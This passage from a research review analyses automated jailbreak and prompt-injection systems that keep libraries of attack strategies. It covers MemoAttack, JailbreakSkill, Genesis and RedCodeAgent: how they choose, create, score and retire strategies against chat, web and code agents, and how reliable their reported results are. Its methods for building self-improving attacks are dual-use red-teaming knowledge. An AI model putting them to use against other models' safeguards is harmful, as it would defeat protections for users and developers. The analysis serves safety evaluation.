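| Mechanism | A name, a description, why the strategy should work, and how to write a prompt with it | Yes |
| Conditions | The situations in which it applies | Yes |
| Examples | Up to three earlier prompts, chosen for similarity to the current request | Yes |
| Evidence | How often the unit was used, and how often it led to progress or success | No |
| Origin | Whether the unit is original or a revision, and of which parent | No |
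| State | Candidate, active, retired or eliminated | No |

MemoAttack builds its first units in a preparatory stage, where it attacks requests without stored units until 50 attacks have succeeded. It keeps the rewrites that clearly raised the score in those attacks and discards everything from failed attacks. A language model then turns the kept rewrites into general strategies.

### Crediting a branch to a unit

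MemoAttack searches a tree of prompts, as TAP does. In each of up to five rounds, it keeps the four highest-scoring prompts and writes four variations of each. The first round starts from only one prompt, so MemoAttack makes at most 4 + 4 × 16 = 68 attempts per request.

For each variation, the system randomly chooses whether to reuse stored units, revise one or invent a new one. By default, the chances are about 37%, 32% and 31%, and the system adjusts them when the search is going badly. The attacker model then receives a short list of units, writes a prompt and lists the units it used. The result counts for or against those units.

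The system credits progress as well as full success. In the preparatory stage, it measures progress as the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a rewrite covered:

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}}}{1-s_{\text{old}}}$$

MemoAttack's scores run from 0 to 1, which removes AutoDAN-Turbo's bias against late improvements. On the ten-point scale, a rise from 7.5 to 9 covers 60% of the remaining distance to 10, while a rise from 1 to 4.5 covers only 39%.

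### Updating the estimate

MemoAttack describes what it knows about a unit's chance of success with a beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a probability. The distribution has two parameters, and each result adds 1 to one of them:

$$(\alpha,\beta)\leftarrow\begin{cases}(\alpha+1,\ \beta) & \text{after a success}\\ (\alpha,\ \beta+1) & \text{after a failure}\end{cases}\qquad\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

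A new unit starts at (1, 1), which gives a mean of 50% and treats every probability as equally likely. A second distribution tracks progress in the same way.

To choose units, MemoAttack uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from each unit's distributions and ranks the units by

$$\text{rank}(m)=\text{draw}(m)+\text{bonus}(m,\text{situation})-\text{penalty if retired}$$

The bonus combines seven factors, including the unit's similarity to the current request and its recent results. The most heavily weighted factor is a penalty for using the same unit twice in a row. Because the draws are random, a unit with little evidence sometimes ranks high and gets another trial. JailbreakSkill uses an upper-confidence-bound rule for the same purpose.

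In an invented example, unit A has succeeded in 3 of 4 trials and unit B in 60 of 100. The example leaves out the bonus and the record of progress.

| Unit | Record | Parameters | Mean | Chance that A's draw is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | (4, 2) | 67% | 66% |
| B | 60 of 100 | (61, 41) | 60% | |
| A after one more failure | 3 of 5 | (4, 3) | 57% | 46% |

A ranking by raw success rate would always put A first, since its rate is 75% and B's is 60%. MemoAttack would put B first about a third of the time, because four trials are too few to estimate A's success rate reliably. If A failed once more, B would usually come first. One more failure for B would lower its mean by only about half a percentage point.

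Units from the preparatory stage start with much higher estimated success rates than newer units. Their parameters begin at 0.001 instead of 1, and the system then adds the results it kept, all from successful attacks. One such result gives a unit an estimated success rate of 99.9%, compared with 67% for a newer unit after its first success. Failures eventually lower the estimate, but a unit with ten of these early successes would still have an estimated rate of 67% after five straight failures.

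This appears to matter in a log of 232 requests to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The units' records contain 1,431 uses and 294 successes, but the log contains 1,366 attempts and 230 successes. Adding the early results would produce roughly this surplus of 65 uses and 64 successes. If that is the explanation, the preparatory units succeeded in 15 of 73 later uses, or 21%, while their recorded success rate is 57%. The units that MemoAttack made by revising others also succeeded 21% of the time.

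### Promotion, merging and retirement

A newly invented or revised unit starts as a candidate. The system promotes it to active use if it performs well and eliminates it if it performs poorly. The system retires active units whose records weaken, but occasionally tries them again and can reactivate them. When the memory exceeds its limit of about 128 units, the system deletes eliminated and old low-priority entries.

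A revised unit inherits part of its parent's evidence, which helps the system decide whether to try the new unit. But the system promotes or retires the unit based only on its own results.

Before adding a unit, MemoAttack checks for an existing one with the same name or a very similar meaning. If the match is active or a candidate, MemoAttack uses it instead of adding the new one. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that near-duplicates, besides taking up storage, split the evidence between them, so none of them builds a reliable record.

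Many related units evidently still pass the check. In the Kimi log, one original unit and its descendants made up 167 of the 730 credited units and accounted for 57% of the credited successes. The number of stored units is therefore a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the system has found, as is the size of AutoDAN-Turbo's library.

Of the 730 units, 534 were used only once and just 14 were used ten times or more. The system rejected 354 candidates, so at least 158 of them had no more than one trial. A strategy that works half the time has an even chance of failing a single trial. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management* instead protects new skills until there is enough evidence to judge them, and warns that a strict size limit can remove skills because of noise.

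### Results on three targets

The MemoAttack evaluation used 50 AdvBench requests for each of Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5. The baselines included GAP, which resembles TAP but reuses evidence from earlier attacks. The table pools results from all three models, except in the last column, which averages the three models' means.

| Attack | Successes out of 150 | Success rate (%) | Attempts per success |
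|---|---|---|---|
| MemoAttack | 147 | 98.0 | 7.4 |
| GAP | 122 | 81.3 | 13.7 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 118 | 78.7 | 22.0 |
| TAP | 67 | 44.7 | 30.1 |

The abstract reports lower success rates for MemoAttack, from 93.33% to 96.67%, which are 10 to 12 points above the best baseline on each target. No whole number of successes out of 50 gives 93.33%, so these figures must come from a different experiment.

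The comparison is probably unfair to AutoDAN-Turbo, which the developers tested after its warm-up but apparently without the longer lifelong stage. The count of attempts also leaves out the extra language model call that MemoAttack makes when it invents or revises a unit, which it did in about 71% of the attempts in the Kimi log.

A larger concern is that the same model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, guided the search and decided which attacks had succeeded. An attack counted as a success when Nemotron scored it 10 out of 10. All four methods could exploit Nemotron's scoring mistakes, but a system with a memory can also learn them, because a unit that reliably earns undeserved high scores builds up a good record and gets used more often. Grading the final answers with a separate evaluator would show how much of MemoAttack's lead remains.

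In a further test, MemoAttack tried 400 requests on Qwen3.5 in sequence. The average number of attempts per request, calculated over the latest 50 requests, fell from 19.74 to 10.92 as the memory filled. This is consistent with learning, but the later requests may have been easier, and a run without memory in the same order would be needed to rule that out.

The developers don't report testing transfer to other targets. They also prepared and tested the system on the same benchmark, so the results don't show how well the units work on other kinds of requests.

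### Removing the memory, the choice and the lifecycle

The developers also tested versions of MemoAttack with parts removed on 72 requests to Kimi K2.5. They kept the attacker model, scorer and budget the same, so these ablations come closer to measuring what a library adds than any AutoDAN-Turbo experiment does.

| Version | Successes out of 72 | Success rate (%) | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
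| Full system | 71 | 98.6 | 7.73 |
| No inventing or revising | 67 | 93.1 | 11.63 |
| No lifecycle | 66 | 91.7 | 10.05 |
| Random choice of units | 61 | 84.7 | 15.98 |
| No memory | 59 | 81.9 | 13.29 |

The memory raised the success rate by 17 points and cut the attempts per success by about 40%. The difference of 12 requests is unlikely to be due to chance. But the attacker model and tree search reached 82% without memory, so on this target the memory mainly helped an already strong attack succeed on more requests and in fewer attempts.

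Choosing units at random produced only two more successes than having none, and it took more attempts per success. The stored strategies therefore helped mainly when the system picked suitable ones. AutoRedTeamer's ablations supported the same conclusion.

The evidence for the lifecycle is weaker. Without it, all units stayed active and five more requests failed. If the lifecycle made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 12% of the time. The lifecycle may help more when queries are limited. After ten attempts per request, the full system succeeded on 73.6% of requests, compared with 61.1% for the version without a lifecycle.

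Results also varied between experiments. In the main test on Kimi K2.5, the full system succeeded on 92% of requests after ten attempts, 18 points more than it did in the ablation experiment. The ablation may have used harder requests or a less developed memory. Running each version several times would show how reliable the smaller differences are.

### When a prompt draws on several units

The attacker model may combine two units in one prompt. If the prompt succeeds, it's unclear whether both units helped or one helped while the other made success less likely. MemoAttack relies on the attacker model's own report of which units it used, and that report may be wrong. A prompt also builds on earlier prompts in its branch, so the last unit may get credit for a success that an earlier unit helped produce.

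Double credit seems to have been rare. The Kimi log has at most 65 more credits than attempts, even if none of the surplus comes from the preparatory stage.

*SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of shared credit in agents that navigate websites, search for information and carry out household tasks in text simulations. Its system gives every skill in use the same credit for a success. Estimating each skill's contribution by leaving it out led to the same retirement decision 93% of the time. Shared credit may therefore be good enough for deciding which skills to discard, at least on those tasks. An attacker model that always combined the same two units would be a harder case, because both would always receive the same credit.

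Even a unit used alone can get undeserved credit, since many requests would have succeeded without it. Comparing attacks with and without the unit would correct for this, but *Beyond Gain* (2026) points out that a difference of zero can mean either that the model succeeds without the skill or that it fails even with it. For a jailbreak library, the first would mean that the unit is redundant, while the second might mean that the target has learned to refuse it.

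Zhang and colleagues' RedEvoAgent avoids much of the problem because it has only one document of attack instructions to revise. In their experiments, this document worked better than a memory that retrieved individual past attacks.

### Ageing strategies

Stored strategies can stop working when developers release better-trained models. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell on newer models, particularly within the same family. But in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the newest of three models, Fable 5.1, was the least robust to TAP and PAP, which succeeded in 8.19% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.72% on Fable 5. *Jailbreak Foundry* also found that the strongest published attacks still had success rates above 90% on up to eight of ten models. Age is therefore a poor reason to delete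 a strategy without testing it on the current target.

MemoAttack would be slow to lower its estimated success rate for a strategy that had stopped working. Its most successful unit has 48 successes in 73 uses and an estimated success rate of 65.8%. That is its lifetime average, so old results evidently count as much as recent ones. If a new model refused everything unit B from the example produced, B's mean would stay above 30% for another hundred failures. The bonus for recent results would speed up the decline only a little. The system would adapt faster if it counted only the latest results or kept a separate record for each target.

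The developers acknowledge that they did not test MemoAttack on models whose safety policies change. Their lifecycle ablation therefore measures how much removing weak units helps against a fixed target. It does not test how well MemoAttack handles units that become outdated as those policies change.

SkillForge offers some evidence that skills can lose their value, although there it happens because the agent using them improves. Of 318 skills that the system retired, 57.2% had once performed well enough to count as stable. Switching off retirement lowered success rates by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points on three benchmarks. Ge and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

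Whether a retired skill should return depends on why it failed. *SELM* (2026) describes a system that moves weak skills to a "graveyard" and does not let them return under the same identity, which keeps useless skills from repeatedly re-entering the library. For jailbreaks, MemoAttack's occasional retrials make more sense, because a strategy that fails on one model may work on another.

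## How JailbreakSkill turns failed attacks into new skills

JailbreakSkill, which Wen and colleagues released in August 2026, first tries a set of published techniques on every request. A language model then analyzes the requests for which none of them worked and writes new techniques for those. MemoAttack, by contrast, learns its first strategies only from successful attacks.

The system stores each technique as a skill, a small set of files containing a description, instructions for rewriting a request and a program that carries them out. All skills have the same interface, so a developer can add, replace or delete one without changing the rest of the system.

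### The starting library

Wen and colleagues drew the 16 starting skills from research papers, code repositories and other public sources. Some disguise the text of a request, some embed it in code or another structured document, and some place it in a fictional or professional setting. Five skills are fixed templates that need no language model. For the other eleven, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrites the request according to the skill's instructions.

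The library contains only techniques that rewrite a request in one step. When a published method relied on repeated search, Wen and colleagues dropped the search and kept any rewriting step that could run alone. AutoRedTeamer's toolbox, by contrast, includes the whole of PAIR. Unlike AutoRedTeamer, JailbreakSkill did not require new entries to reach a minimum success rate.

Wen and colleagues tested how much the skills overlap by trying each one once on every AdvBench and HarmBench request, against eight models. The best single skill for each model and benchmark, chosen with hindsight, succeeded on 54.0% of requests overall, while at least one of the 16 skills succeeded on 72.6%. Some of that difference comes from making 16 attempts instead of one. But the skills also differ in which models and benchmarks they work on. For example, the skill with the highest average success rate across all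 models never succeeded on an AdvBench request to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Which skill goes first

The first stage allows ten queries per request, so the system cannot try all 16 skills and has to decide on an order. It gives each skill a priority based on its record in the request's risk category, such as fraud:

$$\text{priority}=\bar z+0.45\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the skill's mean score in that category, *n* is the number of times the system has tried it there, and *N* is the number of trials of all skills in the category. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way to divide a limited number of trials between options that have done well and options with little evidence. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the system tries the skill more often.

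Suppose a category has records for only two skills, with 24 trials between them:

| Skill | Mean score | Trials | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.179 | 0.779 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 0.401 | 0.901 |

B goes first despite its lower mean because four trials are too few to show that it is really worse than A, and another trial will reveal more about B than about A. If B then scores 0, its mean falls to 0.4 and its priority to 0.761. A's priority rises slightly to 0.781, so A goes first on the next request.

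The example assumes scores from 0 to 1, but the scorer, GPT-4o, grades answers from 1 to 5. If the system uses those grades directly, differences between means are four times as large relative to the bonus.

The system recalculates the priorities after every query and never repeats a skill on the same request. The same records always produce the same order, whereas MemoAttack draws at random. Skills with no record in a category come first, so the system must try every skill at least once in each category before the formula alone determines the order.

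### Results of the first stage

Wen and colleagues compared JailbreakSkill with four other attacks, all limited to ten queries per request, and with a version of JailbreakSkill that tries the same skills in random order. The table shows averages over the eight models and counts each failure as ten queries.

| Attack | AdvBench, ASR@10 (%) | HarmBench, ASR@10 (%) | AdvBench, queries | HarmBench, queries |
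|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 72.0 | 68.1 | 4.14 | 4.63 |
| JailbreakSkill, random order | 63.9 | 60.7 | 5.98 | 6.24 |
| TAP | 70.9 | 54.6 | 5.60 | 6.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 59.1 | 53.6 | 5.84 | 6.26 |

Compared with random order, the ordering rule added 8.1 points on AdvBench and 7.4 on HarmBench, raising the combined share of requests solved from about 62.5% to about 70.3%. When each skill was tested separately, at least one worked on 72.6% of requests, so a perfect order could have solved at most that share. The rule therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the possible improvement, if the separate tests are comparable with the main run.

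However, random order is a weak comparison. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, JailbreakSkill needed fewer than two queries per request on average, so one of its first choices usually worked. A fixed order based on each skill's overall success rate on the target model might have done as well. Testing that order would show whether separate records for each risk category are worth keeping.

The published techniques account for much of the lead over TAP on HarmBench. The 16 skills beat TAP by 6.1 points even in random order, and the ordering rule added the rest of the 13.5-point lead. *Fair ASR*, which shares several authors with JailbreakSkill, also found that simple methods are competitive when every attack gets the same number of queries. Eight human-written templates from one earlier attack succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average across five models, compared with 70.3% for TAP with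 up to a hundred queries.

In the first stage, JailbreakSkill made about three calls per request to the model that writes prompts, compared with TAP's 39 calls for writing and screening them.

The starting skills did worst on some of the newer commercial models. On AdvBench, they succeeded on 13.9% of requests to GPT-5.4, compared with 29.4% for PAIR. TAP also outperformed them on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o also judged which attacks succeeded in the published results, so, as with MemoAttack, the system may favour skills that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

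### Diagnosing the failures

In the second stage, after trying the starting library on the whole benchmark, the system groups the unsolved requests by risk category. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to five representative requests from a category, along with the failed prompts, the target's answers and their scores. Claude looks for a shared cause of the failures. For example, the target may have recognised the harmful aim and refused, or the rewriting may have softened the request so much that the answer was harmless. These problems need opposite remedies, and the success rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

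Claude uses its diagnosis to refine an existing skill, combine two skills or invent a new one. The system tests the result on the unsolved requests in the category and adds it to the library if it passes. It then diagnoses the remaining failures and repeats the process, trying up to 20 new skills on each request. If two newly invented skills in a row bring no improvement, the program makes Claude refine or combine skills instead. When the system moves to another category, it first tries the skills it has already developed.

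One published log covers 123 unsolved fraud and theft requests to GPT-5.4. Sixteen new skills had failed to resolve the category, many of them variations on one idea. Claude concluded that GPT-5.4 now recognized that idea and proposed a different kind of rewriting. The first version solved 7 of 111 requests. Claude judged the approach promising because one of the failures had scored 4 out of 5, and a revised version solved 28 of 105. AutoDAN-Turbo would have recorded little from the early refusals, because it normally creates an entry only when a score rises.

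The experiments don't show how much the diagnosis matters. A useful control would have Claude write the same number of new skills without seeing the failures. Claude is also far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the prompts for the competing attacks, so part of the improvement may come from Claude's knowledge of jailbreaks. Wen and colleagues did not use Claude for the other attacks because it might refuse to write jailbreak prompts directly.

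Studies of other kinds of agents suggest that learning from failures can help, though perhaps only modestly. In *FailForge* (2026), a coding agent solved 54.0% of a set of software-repair tasks before training and 66.2% after training on lessons from persistent failures. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 63.0%, so the lessons may account for only about three of the twelve percentage points gained.

Skills that a model writes for itself can even lower its performance. In *SkillsBench* (2026), three agents wrote their own skills before attempting a range of tasks, and their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Curated skills raised the same agents' success rates by at least 18 points. JailbreakSkill has the advantage over those agents of seeing failed attempts before it writes a skill and testing the skill before keeping it.

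### Twenty more queries

Wen and colleagues ran the second stage on five of the eight models. Their average success rate on AdvBench was 74.2% afterwards, up from 56.7% after the first stage. On HarmBench it was 67.9%, up from 54.5%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the new skills from that of a larger budget, because the second stage allows up to 20 more queries per request. With the same total of 30 queries, TAP reached 75.1% on AdvBench. On HarmBench, the best competing attack was ReNeLLM, at 63.5%.

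The other attacks also improved when their limit rose from ten queries to thirty. The table gives each attack's gain on the same five models and expresses it as a share of the requests still unsolved at ten queries.

| Attack | AdvBench, gain in points | AdvBench, share of unsolved | HarmBench, gain in points | HarmBench, share of unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 17.5 | 40% | 13.4 | 29% |
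| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.0 | 35% | 21.8 | 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 16.4 | 28% | 17.8 | 33% |
| TAP | 12.3 | 33% | 11.3 | 19% |
| PAIR | 13.3 | 20% | 10.3 | 15% |

By the second measure, JailbreakSkill improved the most on AdvBench and came second on HarmBench. The requests it hadn't solved were probably harder than those left unsolved by the other attacks, since it had already solved more of the easy ones. But the other attacks gained between 10 and 26 points without JailbreakSkill's second stage, so its gains of 17.5 and 13.4 points can't all be attributed to new skills.

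GPT-5.4 provides the clearest evidence that the new skills helped. On AdvBench, the success rate on that model rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while no other attack gained more than 16.2 points. Repeating the first stage twice more, with the same odds each time, could have raised the rate to at most

$$1-(1-0.139)^3\approx 36\%$$

The new skills evidently exploited something the starting library had missed. No other result clearly exceeds that library's limit. GPT-5.4 accounted for more than half of the average gain on AdvBench. On the other four models, JailbreakSkill gained an average of 9.8 points, compared with TAP's 13.2. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, JailbreakSkill ranked fourth of the five attacks on AdvBench and third on HarmBench.

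A fairer control would give the starting library the extra 20 queries. The system could try the six skills it had not yet used on a request and then retry the others with new wording. *Fair ASR* shows how much retrying alone can achieve. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that only sends random variations of a request trailed TAP by 17 points after five queries but led it by 4.5 points after a hundred.

### A low bar for new skills

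JailbreakSkill keeps a new skill if it solves at least one unsolved request, which can easily happen by luck. The target's answers and most of the rewritten prompts vary between attempts, so one attempt sometimes succeeds where an equally good one failed. In an extreme case, Nguyen and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, and half of them eventually succeeded.

Suppose that any new prompt has a 2% chance of solving each of 50 remaining requests, whether or not it uses a better technique. A useless skill then passes the test with probability

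$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

The problem grows with the number of unsolved requests:

| Unsolved requests | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least three successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | under 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 8% |
| 100 | 87% | 32% |

Requiring three successes would remove most useless skills when 50 requests remain, but would let through almost a third of them when 100 remain. A better test would retry an old skill on the same requests and accept the new one only if it clearly did better than the old one.

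The system also writes many candidate skills. Wen and colleagues report 0.23 calls to the skill-writing model per request, or roughly a hundred calls in one run through a benchmark. If a sizeable share of the resulting skills are useless, dozens of them could enter the library. The attacker would waste queries on them, since the system tries the skills it has already written on each later category before writing more.

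Stricter tests, such as RedEvoAgent's check on held-out requests, can still admit bad changes. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, revising the attack instructions raised the score on the held-out validation set from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered the final test score from 28.8 to 20.8. The validation set had only 20 cases, compared with 148 in the final test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the revised instructions focused on two tools that suited the validation cases, and that a more varied set might have prevented the mistake.

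*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later system, turned 47 published attacks into programs and had an agent revise them, combine them and invent others. It keeps a candidate only if the candidate's average success rate on 50 requests and four models beats that of a reference skill, such as the one it revises. Of 72 candidates, 65 passed. The agent had already used the same requests to improve each candidate, so passing does not show that a skill works elsewhere.

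Ma and colleagues therefore froze the library and tested some of the best skills on 50 new requests, using the original four models and three others. Averaging their results by type of model gives these success rates:

| Skills tested | Original requests and models (%) | New requests, original models (%) | New requests, new models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five published attacks | 50.2 | 39.2 | 37.5 |
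| Eleven evolved skills | 91.8 | 85.0 | 64.6 |

The evolved skills kept a large lead on new requests and new models, so most of their advantage was genuine. But their success rate fell by about 20 points when the models changed, compared with less than two points for the published attacks. Some of the improvement therefore appears specific to the four models the agent used to develop the skills.

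### Transfer to new requests and models

Wen and colleagues also tested whether JailbreakSkill's new skills work beyond the failures that produced them. They selected the seven that had solved the most previously unsolved requests, then tried each one once on held-out requests from the same benchmark and on 55 requests from another, JailbreakBench. All seven came from runs against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers sent each rewritten prompt unchanged to the source model, where the system had developed the skill, and to two other models.

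| Requests | Source model (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GLM 5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same benchmark | 36.2 | 40.6 | 25.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 29.1 | 35.3 | 20.3 |

These seven skills did too well on their source models for luck to explain the results. Even the weakest succeeded on 16.4% of the held-out requests, far more than the 2% in the example. The revised skill from the GPT-5.4 log had solved 26.7% of the failures it was tested on, and it still solved 23.6% of the held-out requests.

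The four skills developed on GPT-5.4 give the strongest support for the second stage. Each succeeded on a larger share of its held-out requests with one query than the starting library did on the same benchmark with ten. The comparison is imperfect because each skill had its own set of held-out requests, and some sets may have been easier than the full benchmark.

The test doesn't cover the many other skills the system may have kept. Choosing the skills with the most successes also leaves out those most likely to have passed by luck. Testing a random sample of accepted skills would show how well the acceptance rule works.

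DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an easy test of transfer, since the starting library had already succeeded on about 98% of requests to it. The lower averages for GLM 5.2 are more informative, but individual skills varied widely, succeeding on between 0.0% and 58.4% of held-out requests from the original benchmarks. Judging by the published percentages, Wen and colleagues may have tested the skill at 0.0% on only nine requests, yet it counts as much towards the average as skills they tested on more than a hundred.

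### Specific answers that count as failures

GLM 5.2 sometimes provided information even when a skill's success rate was low. One skill succeeded on only 3.0% of requests, but its answers averaged 0.744 on StrongREJECT, which indicates specific and convincing content. Only answers that GPT-4o scored 5 counted as successes, and it gave 57 of the 67 answers a 3 or a 4.

An answer gets a 5 only if it directly fulfils the original request with new and usable help, but it can get a high StrongREJECT score without doing so. For example, if a request for instructions reaches the model as a request for analysis, the model may discuss the subject in detail without giving the instructions. That answer can score high on StrongREJECT and still count as a failed attack.

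The opposite happened with another skill, which succeeded on 55.4% of requests to GLM 5.2 but had an average StrongREJECT score of only 0.355. Its successful answers therefore averaged at most 0.64. GPT-4o produced both sets of grades, so the disagreement probably comes from the different grading instructions.

Partial answers may also be common on other models. After the second stage, JailbreakSkill had a 51.4% success rate on AdvBench requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an average StrongREJECT score of 0.833. If both figures describe the same answers, the failed answers must have had an average score of at least 0.66, even if every successful one had a perfect score.

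StrongREJECT may overstate the danger of these answers, since its grader must choose the higher grade when unsure. A developer would need experts to read the answers that scored 3 or 4 and judge whether they would help someone carry out the original request.

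## Strategy libraries in attacks on web and code agents

Besides answering with text, an agent can buy things, send email, edit files or run code on a user's behalf. Researchers began building strategy libraries for attacks on such agents in 2025, and this changed both the attack and what the attacker can learn from it.

An attack on a web or code agent succeeds when the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. A program can often check this without asking a language model to grade the result, for example by confirming that a file was deleted or that a wrong purchase appears in the log. But getting the agent to agree to a harmful request isn't enough, because it may then fail to carry the request out.

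The attacker can also be someone other than the user. Prompt injection places instructions in text a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its real task. The injection is indirect when the text is a web page, document or tool result that the agent retrieves. As *AgentSys* (2026) points out, an innocent user can trigger such an attack by asking the agent to fetch the content. The resulting action may be one that no safety training forbids because it is normally harmless, such as buying an electric fan when the user asked for a computer.

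Finally, the agent's log can cover many steps, from reading a page to planning and calling a tool, so it shows how far a failed attack got. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses this progress as a signal to train a model that writes injections. The systems below differ mainly in how much of the log they keep and in what form.

### Recombining strategies in Genesis

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Genesis*, attacked agents that carry out tasks on websites. Their attacker can change only a page's HTML, and a person looking at the page must not notice the change. The attacker tries to alter one detail of the agent's next action, such as which stock it buys. An attack succeeds only if the action exactly matches the one the attacker wanted.

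Genesis has an attacker, a scorer and a strategist, which has the same role as AutoDAN-Turbo's summarizer. The scorer gives 10 points for an exact match. Otherwise, a language model reads the agent's log and gives 1 to 9 points for partial progress. The strategist then turns the log into a strategy and saves it with its score and the task description. The strategy can be text that describes an idea or code that specifies a procedure for building the injection.

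Unlike the summarizer, the strategist explains each attempt separately, so failed attempts produce entries too, marked by their low scores.

For a new task, the attacker retrieves the ten strategies with the most similar task descriptions and applies a genetic algorithm to them. A language model randomly alters the strategies that scored below 5 (mutation) and combines the strengths of those that scored above 5 (crossover). The attacker model then reads the old and new strategies and writes the injection, sometimes with a short program that refines it.

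Genesis keeps weak strategies in its library, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm would discard them. Because Genesis retrieves strategies by similarity alone, it can retrieve weak ones instead of better ones.

### What the Genesis library added

Zhang and colleagues built the library on 240 tasks and tested it on 600 others, with up to ten attempts at each. The same language model ran both the attack and the target agent. The table gives average success rates in percent against SeeAct, one of the two web agents they tested. The strongest competing attack, AdvAgent, uses a prompt-writing model that its developers trained in advance.

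| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis, library built in advance | 53.0 | 44.9 | 24.0 |
| Genesis, library empty at the start | 44.5 | 36.1 | 19.3 |
| Genesis, no strategist or library | 29.9 | 23.9 | not reported |
| AdvAgent | 43.6 | 35.0 | 20.0 |

This is close to the comparison missing from the AutoDAN-Turbo experiments. Having a library raised the success rate on GPT-4o by 23 points. About 15 of those points came from a library that started empty and grew during the test, and the rest came from the 240 earlier tasks.

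The 15 points may not all reflect reuse between tasks. If Genesis updates its library after every attempt, as its description suggests, the closest matches on a second attempt at a task include the strategy from the first. By the tenth attempt, nine of the ten retrieved strategies could come from that one task. The library would then serve the same purpose as PAIR's conversation history within a single search. The 8.5 points from the earlier tasks are better evidence of lasting knowledge, although building that library also took extra queries.

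That gain also varied by domain. With GPT-4o, it was 10 to 12 points in finance, medicine and cooking, but only 0.2 points in housing.

Other ablations suggest that the library works mainly because it records what happened:

| Version of Genesis | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 53.0 | 44.9 |
| No mutation | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| No crossover | 41.3 | 35.2 |
| Text strategies only | 48.8 | 42.2 |
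| Code strategies only | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| No scores | 35.1 | 29.8 |
| No scores, but the agent's full responses stored | 50.8 | 42.5 |

Without scores, there is no mutation or crossover, and the attacker model has no information about which strategies worked. A library without scores performed only five or six points better than no library. When Zhang and colleagues added the agent's full responses to the library without scores, they recovered nearly all the lost performance, still without any recombination. A good record of each attempt therefore seems able to largely replace the genetic algorithm. Code alone also contributed little, although combining it with text helped.

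### Moving the Genesis library between models

Zhang and colleagues also tested libraries built with one model on attacks run with another. In these tests, the version that starts with an empty library serves as a control, which Liu and colleagues' transfer experiments lacked.

| Model in the test | No earlier library | Library from GPT-4o | Library from Gemini 2.5 Flash | Library from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
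| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.1 | 41.7 | 44.9 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 24.0 |

The evidence that strategies transfer between models is mixed, though Zhang and colleagues call them highly transferable. On GPT-4o, borrowed libraries did slightly better than the model's own. On GPT-5, they added only 1.5 and 2.2 points, or about 9 and 13 tasks out of 600, which could be chance. GPT-5's library also added just 2.1 points on Gemini.

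Changing the model changed both the attacker and the target, so these results can't show which one limits transfer. The low success rates on GPT-5 may mean that it resists injections or that it writes less effective ones.

A later system, PIMiner, organises attack history into a hierarchical memory and has a router select strategies for each test case. Its developers' paper, *Agent Against Agent* (2026), reports that it transfers well to new targets and new attacker models.

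### Storing whole attempts in RedCodeAgent

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attacks agents that write and run code. The attacker is the user and asks for the risky action directly, so the attack is a jailbreak. RedCodeAgent runs the target in an isolated environment and uses scripts to check whether the target's code had the intended effect. The main test has 810 cases, 30 for each of 27 kinds of risk.

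On the agent OpenCodeInterpreter, plain requests succeeded 55.5% of the time, and the agent refused only 14.7%. In the remaining 30%, it tried and failed. This helps explain why several established jailbreak methods lowered the success rate, to 29.3% in the case of the older AutoDAN. A rewritten prompt may avoid a refusal but obscure the task, so that the agent writes code that does something else.

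RedCodeAgent chooses among five tools for rewriting requests, queries the target, reads the result and tries again. After a success, it saves the entire attempt: every tool call and the reason for it, the target's responses, the time taken and a written reflection. It doesn't condense the attempt into a general strategy or save failed attempts.

For a new case, it retrieves the three saved attempts with the highest value of

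$$s_{\text{risk}}+s_{\text{description}}-0.02\,L$$

where the first two terms measure similarity to the current kind of risk and the specific request, and *L* is the number of steps in the saved attempt. With invented numbers, an attempt with similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 and three steps gets 1.44. One with similarities of 0.85 and 0.75 but ten steps gets only 1.40, so the shorter attempt ranks higher.

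The full system succeeded on 72.5% of cases against OpenCodeInterpreter and 75.9% against an agent built on ReAct, a common design that alternates reasoning and tool calls. Guo and colleagues then varied the memory:

| Target | Memory from the same kind of risk | Memory from all kinds | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
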